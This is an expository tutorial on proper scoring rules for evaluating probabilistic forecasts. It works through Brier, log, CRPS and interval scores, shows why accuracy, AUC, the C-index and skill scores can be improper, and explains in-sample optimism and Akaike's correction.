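# Comparing predictive models with proper scoring rules on unseen data

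## What does it mean to score a predictive model?

A predictive model is a procedure for assigning probabilities to things that nobody has yet observed. Examples include a weather service's computer program, a formula that turns a patient's blood pressure into a chance of a stroke, and a football fan who writes down odds before each match. A common way to compare two models is to have both forecast the same events, wait for the outcomes, score each forecast against its outcome, and compare the average scores. The formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a score is called a scoring rule. The arithmetic seldom goes beyond squares and logarithms. Comparisons mostly go wrong because of luck or because a model is scored on data used to build it.

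### Forecasts, outcomes and scores

A model predicts an outcome by assigning probabilities to its possible values before anyone sees it. These probabilities make up the model's predictive distribution. Rain tomorrow has two possible values, so the probability of rain determines the whole distribution. A football match has three possible results. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes prediction contests in the mathematics department at York, where everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. One entry for an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Tonight's minimum temperature can take any value in a continuous range, so its distribution is a curve called a probability density. The area under the curve between any two temperatures is the probability that the minimum falls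 between them.

A single best guess leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Two models may both predict 3 degrees for tonight, one give or take one degree and the other give or take five. A fruit grower worried about frost will act differently on the two forecasts.

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write this number as S(P, y), where P is the forecast and y the outcome, and treat it as a penalty, so smaller scores are better.

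Two scoring rules will do for most purposes when the outcome is yes or no. Code the outcome y as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let p be the forecast probability of rain. The Brier score is the squared difference between them:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score ranges from 0, for a completely certain forecast that turns out right, to 1, for a completely certain forecast that turns out wrong. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

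The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = −ln p if it rains, −ln(1 − p) if it stays dry

The score is again 0 for a forecast that gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs, and it is 0.69 for a forecast that gives that outcome probability 0.5. The score has no upper limit. Roulston points out in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"* that a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite score. Roulston uses base-2 logarithms, which multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves rankings unchanged. For a numerical outcome such as temperature, the score uses the probability density at the observed value instead of a probability.

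With more than two possible outcomes, the log score stays the same, while the Brier score adds up a squared difference for each outcome. If Brazil wins, the entry above has differences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and MacKay halves the sum of their squares to get 0.19. Halving is a convention, and readers of older work can misread scores that don't follow it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), did not halve the sum. He counted the squared difference once for rain and once for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice the modern ones.

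### Two forecasters, five days

Suppose that Ada and Ben each give a probability of rain for five days, and that it rains on the first and the fourth.

| Day | Weather | Ada's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ada, Brier | Ben, Brier | Ada, log | Ben, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2 | dry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | dry | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
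| 4 | rain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| 5 | dry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | | 0.078 | 0.206 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

On day 4, for example, Ben gave rain a probability of 0.2 and it rained. The Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the log score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

The bottom row shows the average daily scores. Ada's average is lower under both rules, but someone who stopped scoring after the first or second day would have preferred Ben.

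The first day's scores are weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose the true chance of rain on day 1 was 0.7, exactly as Ada forecast. The expected score of a forecast is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by the true probability of the outcome that produces it. Ada's Brier score is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Ben's is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Both of these scoring rules are proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Ben still scores better than Ada whenever it rains, which is seven times in ten. His score is better by only 0.08 on those days and worse by 0.32 on the others, so Ada's advantage takes a while to show.

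Five days of scores provide very little evidence of who is the better forecaster, even though Ada knows the true probability and Ben is off by 0.2. If that same day is repeated five times, each with an independent 0.7 chance of rain and the same two forecasts, Ada finishes ahead only if at least two days are dry, which has a probability of 47%. They tie if exactly one day is dry, and Ben wins if none are. Over a hundred such days, Ada finishes ahead about 98% of the time.

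Except in invented examples, nobody knows the true probability, so we can't calculate the expected score. We use the average score to estimate it. As the number of cases grows, the average approaches the expected score, so the forecaster who has the true probability gets the lower score in the long run. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set this result as an exercise.

The comparison also depends on Ada and Ben having forecast the same days, because some days are harder to forecast than others. Ada's Brier score averages 0.025 over days 2 and 5 but 0.113 over the other three, which were harder to forecast. Difficulty also varies between places. MacKay considers a dry place where it rains on one day in ten. Someone who forecasts 0.1 there every day can expect a Brier score of 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, forecasting 0.5 every day gives an expected score of 0.25,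 and a skilled forecaster who gets down to 0.15 still looks worse than the person who always forecasts 0.1 in the dry place. MacKay concludes that scores from contests over different sets of events cannot be compared fairly.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) are a little less absolute in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report version of the standard reference on the subject. They write that scores are directly comparable when they refer to "exactly the same set of situations", and that otherwise it takes considerable care to separate a forecaster's skill from the ease of the season. When the cases do match, Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, recommends looking at the difference between the models' scores on each case. A hard case tends to raise every model's score, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared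 effect. Ada's Brier score minus Ben's is 0.08, 0.03, −0.27, −0.48 and 0 over the five days, so almost all of Ada's lead comes from the third and fourth days.

### Fitting, choosing and reporting

Most models contain numbers that have to be set from data, such as how strongly a fall in air pressure raises the chance of rain. Setting these numbers is called fitting, and a scoring rule can be used to do it by taking the values that give the lowest average score on the data at hand. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that with the log score this is the same as maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of estimation in statistics. After several models have been fitted, the next step is choosing which one to keep. The last step is reporting, which means telling users how well to expect the chosen model to do.

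All three jobs use average scores, but a score that is good enough for one may not be good enough for another. Choosing a model only requires the differences between scores to be right. If every model's score were too low by the same 0.05, the best model would still come first, but reporting its score would give a figure that was off by 0.05. MacKay won the York department's first contest, in 2010, with back-of-the-envelope probabilities, and did much worse once other entrants started using data from the football federations. The win showed that the other entrants were weaker, but not how good MacKay's probabilities were in absolute terms.

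If we choose the model with the best score on some data, that score can overstate how well the model will predict new data, even if no model was fitted. Suppose rain is a coin toss each day, and 32 models each forecast a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of rain from a fixed list. There are exactly 32 possible lists for the first five days, and each model has a different one. One model will therefore forecast 0.9 on every rainy day and 0.1 on every dry day. Its average Brier score over those days will be 0.01, which is close to perfect. On the sixth day, its expected score is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 0.5.

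A model's in-sample score is its score on data used to fit or choose the model, and its out-of-sample score is its score on data used for neither. Data that a modeller deliberately sets aside for out-of-sample scoring is called held-out data. In a football prediction contest, nobody needs to hold data out because the matches have not happened yet.

In-sample scores can appear where readers may not expect them, such as in a baseline. Brier's paper lists ten real forecasts, which score 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Brier calculates that a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best by saying 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. But 0.3 is the frequency of rain on those same ten occasions, and Brier notes that in practice the forecaster would not know it in advance. Someone who had said 0.2 every time, based on past climate records,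 would have scored 0.44. The gap between 0.42 and 0.44 is small because only one number was fitted to the ten occasions.

Lindgren gives a cleaner demonstration with simulated data, where the true model is known. Lindgren simulated 20 observations from a model in which both the average and the spread of the outcome change with a second variable, x, fitted a model of exactly the right form to them, and then simulated 2,000 new observations. The models are compared on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, where lower is better. For normal (bell-curve) forecasts like these, it equals twice the log score minus a constant. On the original 20 observations, the fitted model scores 0.943 and the true model 1.002, so the fitted model appears to be better. On the 2,000 new observations, the fitted model scores 1.510 and the true model 1.082. The fitted model had adapted to chance features of the first 20 observations,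 which statisticians call overfitting when it is harmful. The rise from 0.943 to 1.510 overstates the effect because Lindgren drew the new observations from a range of x twice as wide as the old one, which is the problem of unmatched cases again. Comparing the two models on the same data avoids this problem.

### Which direction is better

From here on, lower is better for every score. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that most of the recent literature uses this convention, but readers will still meet many sources that don't. Gneiting and Raftery define scores as rewards for the forecaster to maximise, so their formulas have the opposite sign and their inequalities are reversed. MacKay's scores also have the opposite sign. Bayesian statisticians often report the elpd, or expected log predictive density, which is minus the expected total log score for new data, so higher is better. Under that convention,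 Ada's total over the five days is −1.55 and Ben's is −2.84, so Ada still has the better score.

Negative log scores can appear in a table whether higher or lower scores are better. When lower is better, the log score of a probability is never negative, but the log score of a density is negative if the density exceeds 1. For example, a forecast with density 2 at the observed temperature scores −0.69. A safer way to identify the convention is to check whether an obviously bad forecast has a high or low score.

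### Where the idea came from

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and people had already been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than fifty years. In his 1950 paper, he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out what the grading system would favour than to work out the weather, and he meant the squared difference to fix this. In 1952 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested the log score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of a scoring rule that favours honest probabilities back at least to Good's paper, while Waghmare and Ziegel credit its first clear statement to John McCarthy in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman, based on the stated probabilities and the weather that followed, so that the weatherman would give the real ones. This work all concerned people's opinions.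 In the 1970s, Mervyn Stone (1974) and Seymour Geisser separately proposed to judge statistical models in the same spirit, by how well they predict observations left out of the fit.

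## Why must a scoring rule be proper?

When the true chance of rain is 0.7, Ada's forecast of 0.7 has a better expected Brier score than Ben's 0.9. Some scoring rules that look just as sensible would put Ben ahead. Suppose a contest pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that Ada earns 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. A forecaster who says p can expect to earn

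0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This amount grows with p, so the best report is p = 1. On average Ada earns 0.58, Ben earns 0.66, and someone who says rain is certain earns 0.70.

Written as a penalty, the same rule is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |p − y|. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a training course on weather forecasts, gives an example where the true chance is 0.4. The expected penalty is 0.48 for the honest forecast of 0.4 and 0.40 for a forecast of 0. Under this rule, the best forecast is always 0 or 1, unless the true chance is exactly 0.5.

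A scoring rule should be proper even when the forecaster is a computer model, which can't be influenced by a prize. People use scores to choose and tune models, and with this rule they would end up with overconfident ones. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) similarly argues that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone wants to influence a forecaster.

### The definition, and proofs for two rules

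Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of the forecast P when the outcome really follows the distribution Q. A scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The stricter condition is needed because a rule that gives every forecast a score of 0 is proper, and also useless.

For the Brier score, let q be the true chance of rain and p the forecast. The expected score is

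q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With q = 0.7 the second term is 0.21, which is Ada's expected score. Ben's is higher by 0.2² = 0.04.

The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, as p changes, is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is lowest only at p = q. The log score is therefore strictly proper too.

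With more than two outcomes, a standard inequality does the work: ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Suppose outcome i has true probability qᵢ and forecast probability pᵢ, all of them positive. The forecast's expected log score exceeds that of the truth by

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ −Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 0

So no forecast beats the truth, and only the truth itself ties.

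In each case the expected score has two parts. The first is the expected score of the true distribution, S(Q, Q), which Waghmare and Ziegel call the entropy and which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The second is the divergence, the expected score lost by issuing P instead of Q. For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)². For the log score, they are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory.

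A divergence can change when the forecast and the true probability are swapped. Under the log score, it is 0.15 when the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, but 0.12 when the two are swapped. Under the Brier score, it is 0.04 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery credit the statistician Leonard Savage with showing that, for yes-or-no outcomes, any symmetric divergence from a proper rule is essentially the Brier divergence.

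### Building a proper rule from a curve

The Brier and log scores belong to a large family of proper scoring rules, and for yes-or-no outcomes a graph can describe the whole family. The horizontal axis shows the true probability of rain, q, and the vertical axis shows the expected score. For a fixed forecast p, the expected score is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0), where S(p, 1) is the score if it rains and S(p, 0) is the score if it stays dry. Each forecast therefore has its own straight line, which runs from S(p, 0) at the left edge to S(p, 1) at the right edge.

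If the rule is proper, the lowest line at each q is the one for the forecast p = q. The entropy H(q) is therefore the lower edge of a collection of straight lines, which is always concave, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch. The line for forecast p touches this edge at q = p and never passes below it, so it is a tangent.

The argument also works backwards. Draw any smooth concave curve H, take its tangent at p, and read off the heights of the tangent at the two edges:

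S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p)

Here H′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. A tangent to a concave curve never lies below the curve, so the resulting rule is proper. It is strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments. The divergence is the vertical gap between the tangent and the curve.

The Brier score comes from the arch H(q) = q(1 − q). At Ben's forecast of 0.9, the tangent has slope −0.8 and meets the edges at heights 0.81 and 0.01, which are Ben's scores on dry and rainy days. Above q = 0.7, the tangent is at 0.25 and the arch at 0.21, so the gap is again 0.04. A different arch, H(q) = √(q(1 − q)), gives a rule with a penalty of ½√((1 − p)/p) if it rains and ½√(p/(1 − p)) if it stays dry. The construction guarantees that this rule is proper, though few people would guess so from the formulas.

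Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, which turns the arch upside down, so their theorem is about convex functions. McCarthy published a version in 1956 for outcomes with finitely many values, and Savage published another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made the result rigorous and extended it to outcomes of any kind, replacing the tangent line with a higher-dimensional equivalent.

The downward bend also means that extra information never makes the best achievable expected score worse. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.9 on half of all days and 0.1 on the rest. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of day apart does best by forecasting 0.5, for an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one who can tell them apart gets 0.09 by forecasting the actual chance each day.

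### Accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the proportion of cases that a model classifies correctly. If we count a forecast above 0.5 as a prediction of rain, the lowest achievable error rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q, where q is the true chance of rain. On the graph, this rate forms two straight lines that meet at q = 0.5. All forecasts above 0.5 share one line, so when the true chance is 0.7, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 have the same expected accuracy. Accuracy is still proper here, but it doesn't reward the correct forecast of 0.7 over the other two.

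Accuracy is not a proper score when the cut-off for classifying patients is anything other than 50%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model called ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery if that chance is at least 10%. This cut-off implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating too extensively on a benign tumour, but accuracy counts both errors equally. If a woman's true chance of cancer is 20%, an honest forecast puts her in the high-risk group, which has a 20% chance of being correct. A false forecast of 5% puts her in the low-risk group, which has an 80% chance of being correct, so it has the higher expected accuracy.

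Among 894 women, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours than the ADNEX model's probabilities implied. When they adjusted the probabilities to fit the observed frequencies better, every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the summary measures of classification, including accuracy, got markedly worse.

Measures of ranking have another limitation, which is that they depend only on the order of the forecasts. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the cut-off for more extensive surgery. The true probabilities achieve the best possible AUC, but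 so does any set of numbers that puts patients in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting the AUC alongside a calibration plot, because it is useful to know how well a model separates the sick from the healthy.

The concordance index, or C-index, extends the idea to the time until an event such as death. It is the proportion of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, show that a wrong model can have a higher C-index than the true risks. In their example, everyone has the same 63% chance of an event by a fixed date. A biological marker affects the timing of events but not the chance of having one by that date. The true risks are therefore tied, and their C-index is 50%, the same as guessing. A model that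 wrongly varies the predicted risk with the marker gets 61.9%. This happens because the C-index scores a forecast of whether an event will happen by a date against the order in which events happen. An AUC for whether the event has happened by that date avoids the problem, though it still measures only ranking.

The C-index remains very popular. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims or did not properly handle patients whose event times were unknown. That figure includes papers that partly met the criteria. They also note that a model that predicts twice the true survival time for every patient can still have a high C-index.

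### Scores for numerical outcomes

For numerical outcomes, the linear score is the forecast's density at the observed value, and higher is better. It is the counterpart of scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecast of exactly that distribution scores 0.28 on average. A forecast that spreads all its probability evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.38, even though 62% of outcomes fall outside that range, where it gave zero probability.

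Statisticians have used similar rules to choose models. One criterion from the 1990s adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the variance of the predictive distribution. Gneiting and Raftery note that the best forecast under this rule is a single number with no uncertainty, because any stated variance adds to the penalty. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Lindgren used in the simulation described earlier, avoids this problem by dividing the squared error by the stated variance and adding the logarithm of that variance. A forecast is then penalized, on average, for stating either too little uncertainty or too much.

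The log score is strictly proper for densities, but it gives no credit for near misses. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, gives an example with three ordered categories in which the outcome falls in the third. A forecaster who was certain of the second category gets the same log score and the same Brier score as one who was certain of the first. The log score can also cause problems when forecasters give a density for outcomes that take only certain values. Gneiting and Raftery report that in a 2005 forecasting challenge it encouraged entrants to put artificial spikes of density on those values.

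The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids both problems. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is x or lower. For a threshold x, the event "x or lower" either happens or does not, so the forecast has a Brier score for it. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y was x or lower, and 0 otherwise. The true distribution has the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so it also has the best total. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. An equivalent formula is

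CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E denotes an average. The first term is the typical distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second makes allowance for a forecast that admits its uncertainty. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

The score is in the same units as the outcome. Suppose two normal forecasts for tonight's minimum temperature both have a mean of 3 degrees, but one has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the other of 5. If the minimum turns out to be 3 degrees, the narrow forecast scores 0.23 degrees and the wide one 1.17. If it turns out to be 7 degrees, the narrow forecast scores 3.44 and the wide one 2.38. In the second case, a prediction of exactly 3 degrees, with no spread, would score 4.

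Some forecasters give only a range, such as a 95% interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The interval score for a range from l to u adds a penalty for missing to the width:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 40 to the score. Raising the upper end u by a small amount d always adds d to the width, but it reduces the penalty by (2/α)d whenever the outcome lies above u. On average, these two effects balance when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2, or 2.5%, and the expected score is lowest there. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the score is proper.

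Gneiting and Raftery tested a seemingly simpler rule, which is to require that intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time and then prefer the narrowest. They simulated a series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one, and compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts.

| Interval | Contained the outcome | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
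| Based on the true distribution given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 8.0 |
| Designed for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.3 |

The scores in the original table are twice what the formula gives, which does not affect the ranking. The intervals that were narrowest on average did not score best. They are designed to save width by shrinking to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict, which is when a user most needs a range. They are more cautious where extra caution adds little width.

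### Sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest

Gneiting and Raftery also tried proper and improper scores on real weather forecasts. The University of Washington ran a weather model five times for each forecast, starting from conditions supplied by different weather centres. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread suggests how uncertain the forecast is. The data were 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, made 48 hours ahead between January and June 2000, each paired with the pressure later observed.

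The ensemble had too little spread. The typical error of its average forecast was 3.30 millibars, but the typical standard deviation among its five members was only 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution centred on the five-member average. They set its standard deviation to the ensemble's multiplied by an inflation factor, r, and looked for the r that gave the best average score. Since the ensemble's spread was too small, a sensible scoring rule should give the best average score at an r above 1.

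The comparison used six scores, four of them proper: the log score, the CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score. The quadratic and spherical scores correct the linear score for the concentration of the forecast. If p(y) is the forecast density at the outcome and C is the integral of the squared density, which is large for a narrow forecast, the quadratic score is the reward 2p(y) − C and the spherical score is the reward p(y)/√C. The two improper scores were the linear score itself and the probability score, whose reward is the probability that the forecast puts within 1 millibar of the observed pressure.

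| Score | Proper? | Best inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | yes | 2.18 |
| Log score | yes | 2.41 |
| Linear score | no | 0.05 |
| Probability score | no | 0.02 |

The forecasts needed more spread to optimize any of the four proper scores, but almost no spread to optimize either of the two improper ones. An inflation factor of 0.05 implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.1 millibars, for forecasts with a typical error of 3.3 millibars. Meteorologists had proposed one of the improper scores, the probability score, in 1999 and used it to assess ensembles.

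The interval forecasts agreed with the proper scores. The 50% intervals contained 50% of the outcomes at r = 1.78, and the 90% intervals contained 90% at r = 2.11. The interval score was best at r = 1.56 for the 50% intervals and at r = 1.72 for the 90% intervals.

Gneiting and Raftery selected each r on the same data that they used to score it, but with only one number to choose and 16,015 cases, overfitting cannot explain a gap between 0.05 and 1.62. The proper scores gave different values of r because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution ranks first. A stretched normal curve is at best an approximation to that distribution, and proper scores can rank such approximations differently. The log score gave the largest r because the five runs sometimes agreed almost perfectly and were still wrong, and it penalises such forecasts very heavily unless r is large.

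### Skill scores

Meteorologists try to allow for differences in difficulty between places and seasons with a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast, often the long-run frequency of the event. When a perfect forecast scores 0, as with the Brier score, the formula is

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecasts) / (average score of the reference)

Higher skill is better, contrary to the convention used elsewhere. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative skill.

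Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. This is because the reference forecast's score also depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference forecast is always a 0.2 chance of rain. Its Brier score is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Dividing a single forecast's Brier score by the reference's therefore makes an error on a dry day count sixteen times as much as an equal error on a rainy one. A forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 0.7 then maximises expected skill by forecasting 0.13.

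The fault almost disappears when there are many forecasts. Suppose the same day is scored together with 99 others, each with a 0.2 chance of rain. The reference's total score is now about 16 whether or not it rains on that one day, and the best report for that day is about 0.69. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general result for the Brier skill score to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is exactly proper, because it relied on unjustified approximations.

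Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless list the same measure, under the name scaled Brier score, as strictly proper. This is wrong by the definition, but it makes little practical difference for a test on hundreds of patients. The division also cannot change the order of models tested on the same cases against the same reference, since it divides all their scores by the same number. The distortion is greater when someone calculates skill separately for many small groups of forecasts, such as single weeks, and then averages the results. Averaging the raw scores over all the cases and then dividing once keeps it small.

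## Why does fit to past data overstate how well a model will predict?

Proper scoring rules do not protect against overfitting. Propriety guarantees that the true probabilities have the best expected score, but fitting uses the average score on one particular sample, where some other forecast nearly always does better. Suppose a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. A forecaster who gives heads the same probability p on every toss has an average Brier score of

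0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is the formula from the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the sample frequency of 0.7 in place of the true probability. The best forecast on these ten tosses is therefore 0.7, which scores 0.21, while the true probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. On new tosses, the expected score is still 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, but it is 0.29 for a forecast of 0.7.

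The same thing happens with any proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel describe fitting by a scoring rule as minimising the expected score as if outcomes followed the sample's distribution. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecast that scores best is then one that reproduces the sample, including its chance variation. Maximum likelihood, which minimises the in-sample log score, would also give 0.7 for the coin.

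*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces the word "optimism" for this bias to a 1986 paper by the statistician Bradley Efron. Optimism is an average over all possible samples. If we fit p to many separate sets of ten tosses of a fair coin, the in-sample Brier score averages 0.225 and the score on new tosses averages 0.275, so the optimism is 0.05.

### The cost of each coefficient

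Optimism has a simple formula in linear regression, where a model predicts a numerical outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. Least squares chooses the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error. If the forecasts are normal distributions with a known standard deviation, these coefficients also minimise the log score.

Suppose each of n outcomes is a true mean plus independent noise with variance σ², and a model with d coefficients can match the true means exactly. The n noise values are the coordinates of an arrow in n-dimensional space. The arrow's expected squared length is nσ², with σ² from each of n perpendicular directions. Changing the coefficients can move the model's predictions in only d of these directions.

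Least squares finds the predictions closest to the observed outcomes. Starting from the true means, it moves the predictions as far towards the noise as those d directions allow. The part of the noise in the d directions, with expected squared length dσ², ends up in the predictions. The rest, with expected squared length (n − d)σ², remains as error. Dividing by n gives

expected in-sample squared error = σ²(1 − d/n)

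Now suppose we observe new outcomes at the same inputs. The true means are the same, but the noise is new. Each error is now the new noise minus the old noise that went into the prediction. The two are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up to nσ² + dσ², and

expected squared error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + d/n)

The optimism is the difference, 2σ²d/n. Half of it comes from the in-sample error being lower than that of the true means, and half from the new error being higher. With 20 cases and a noise variance of 1, the results are:

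| Prediction | In-sample error | Error on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The true means | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model with 2 coefficients | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Model with 10 coefficients | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The model with ten coefficients looks much the best in sample and is the worst on new outcomes.

In this example, the eight extra coefficients correspond to no real effects. If the smaller model left out something important, its systematic error would add the same amount to both of its columns, and the larger model would predict new outcomes better if that amount exceeded 0.4. This threshold shrinks as data accumulate. With 20,000 cases, eight unnecessary coefficients would add only 0.0004 to the error on new outcomes. In sample, adding coefficients never worsens the fit, whether or not they are useful.

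Overfitting also makes a model's forecast distributions too narrow. Maximum likelihood sets the variance of the forecasts equal to the in-sample average squared error. The model with ten coefficients would therefore have a forecast standard deviation of about 0.7, although its typical error on new outcomes is about 1.2. Its 95% intervals would contain only about 70% of new outcomes.

### Efron's covariance formula

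Efron found a formula for optimism that holds for any method of fitting. If yᵢ is the outcome in case i and ŷᵢ is the fitted model's prediction for it, then for squared error

optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance measures how far the prediction for a case tends to move with that case's own outcome, such as whether the fitted prediction would also have been higher if noise had pushed the outcome up. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) calls this the outcome's "self-influence".

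We can prove this by expanding the in-sample squared error, (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², and the squared error for a new outcome at the same input, (yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)². The terms yᵢ² and yᵢ*² have the same expected value, and ŷᵢ² appears in both expansions, so only the cross terms, −2yᵢŷᵢ and −2yᵢ*ŷᵢ, can differ in expected value. The new outcome is independent of the prediction, so the expected value of yᵢ*ŷᵢ is the product of the two means. The expected value of yᵢŷᵢ is the same product plus the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ. The in-sample error is therefore lower by twice this covariance, on average.

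A forecast fixed in advance does not change with the data, so its covariance with the outcomes and its optimism are zero. If we predict every outcome with the sample mean, each outcome has weight 1/n in its own prediction, and the covariances add up to σ². They add up to nσ² if the fitted model repeats each observed outcome. Dividing the sum by σ² gives the degrees of freedom, a measure of flexibility that is 1 for the sample mean and n for the model that repeats the data. For least squares it is d, which gives the same optimism as before.

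The formula also accounts for searching among the inputs, which counting coefficients does not. Suppose we have 100 cases and 50 uncorrelated inputs, none related to the outcome, and we keep only the input that fits best. The final model has one coefficient, which would use one degree of freedom if we had picked the input in advance but uses about 6.5 because we picked the best of 50.

### Akaike's correction

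If we know a model's optimism, we can add it back to the in-sample score. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out in 1973 how to do this for the log score. The quantity he wanted to estimate, as Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, define it, is the average log-likelihood of a second data set under a model fitted to the first. Akaike showed that the log-likelihood of the first data set is too high by about one unit for each fitted parameter. In terms of scores, the correction is

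estimated total log score on new data = in-sample total log score + k

where k is the number of parameters. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is twice this amount.

The argument is similar to the one for least squares. In a large sample, the total log score is a bowl-shaped function of the parameters near its lowest point. Noise in the sample shifts the bottom of the bowl away from the best parameter values. Moving the parameters from their best values to the bottom lowers the in-sample total by half a unit per parameter, on average. It raises the total on new data by the same amount, so the average gap is one unit per parameter.

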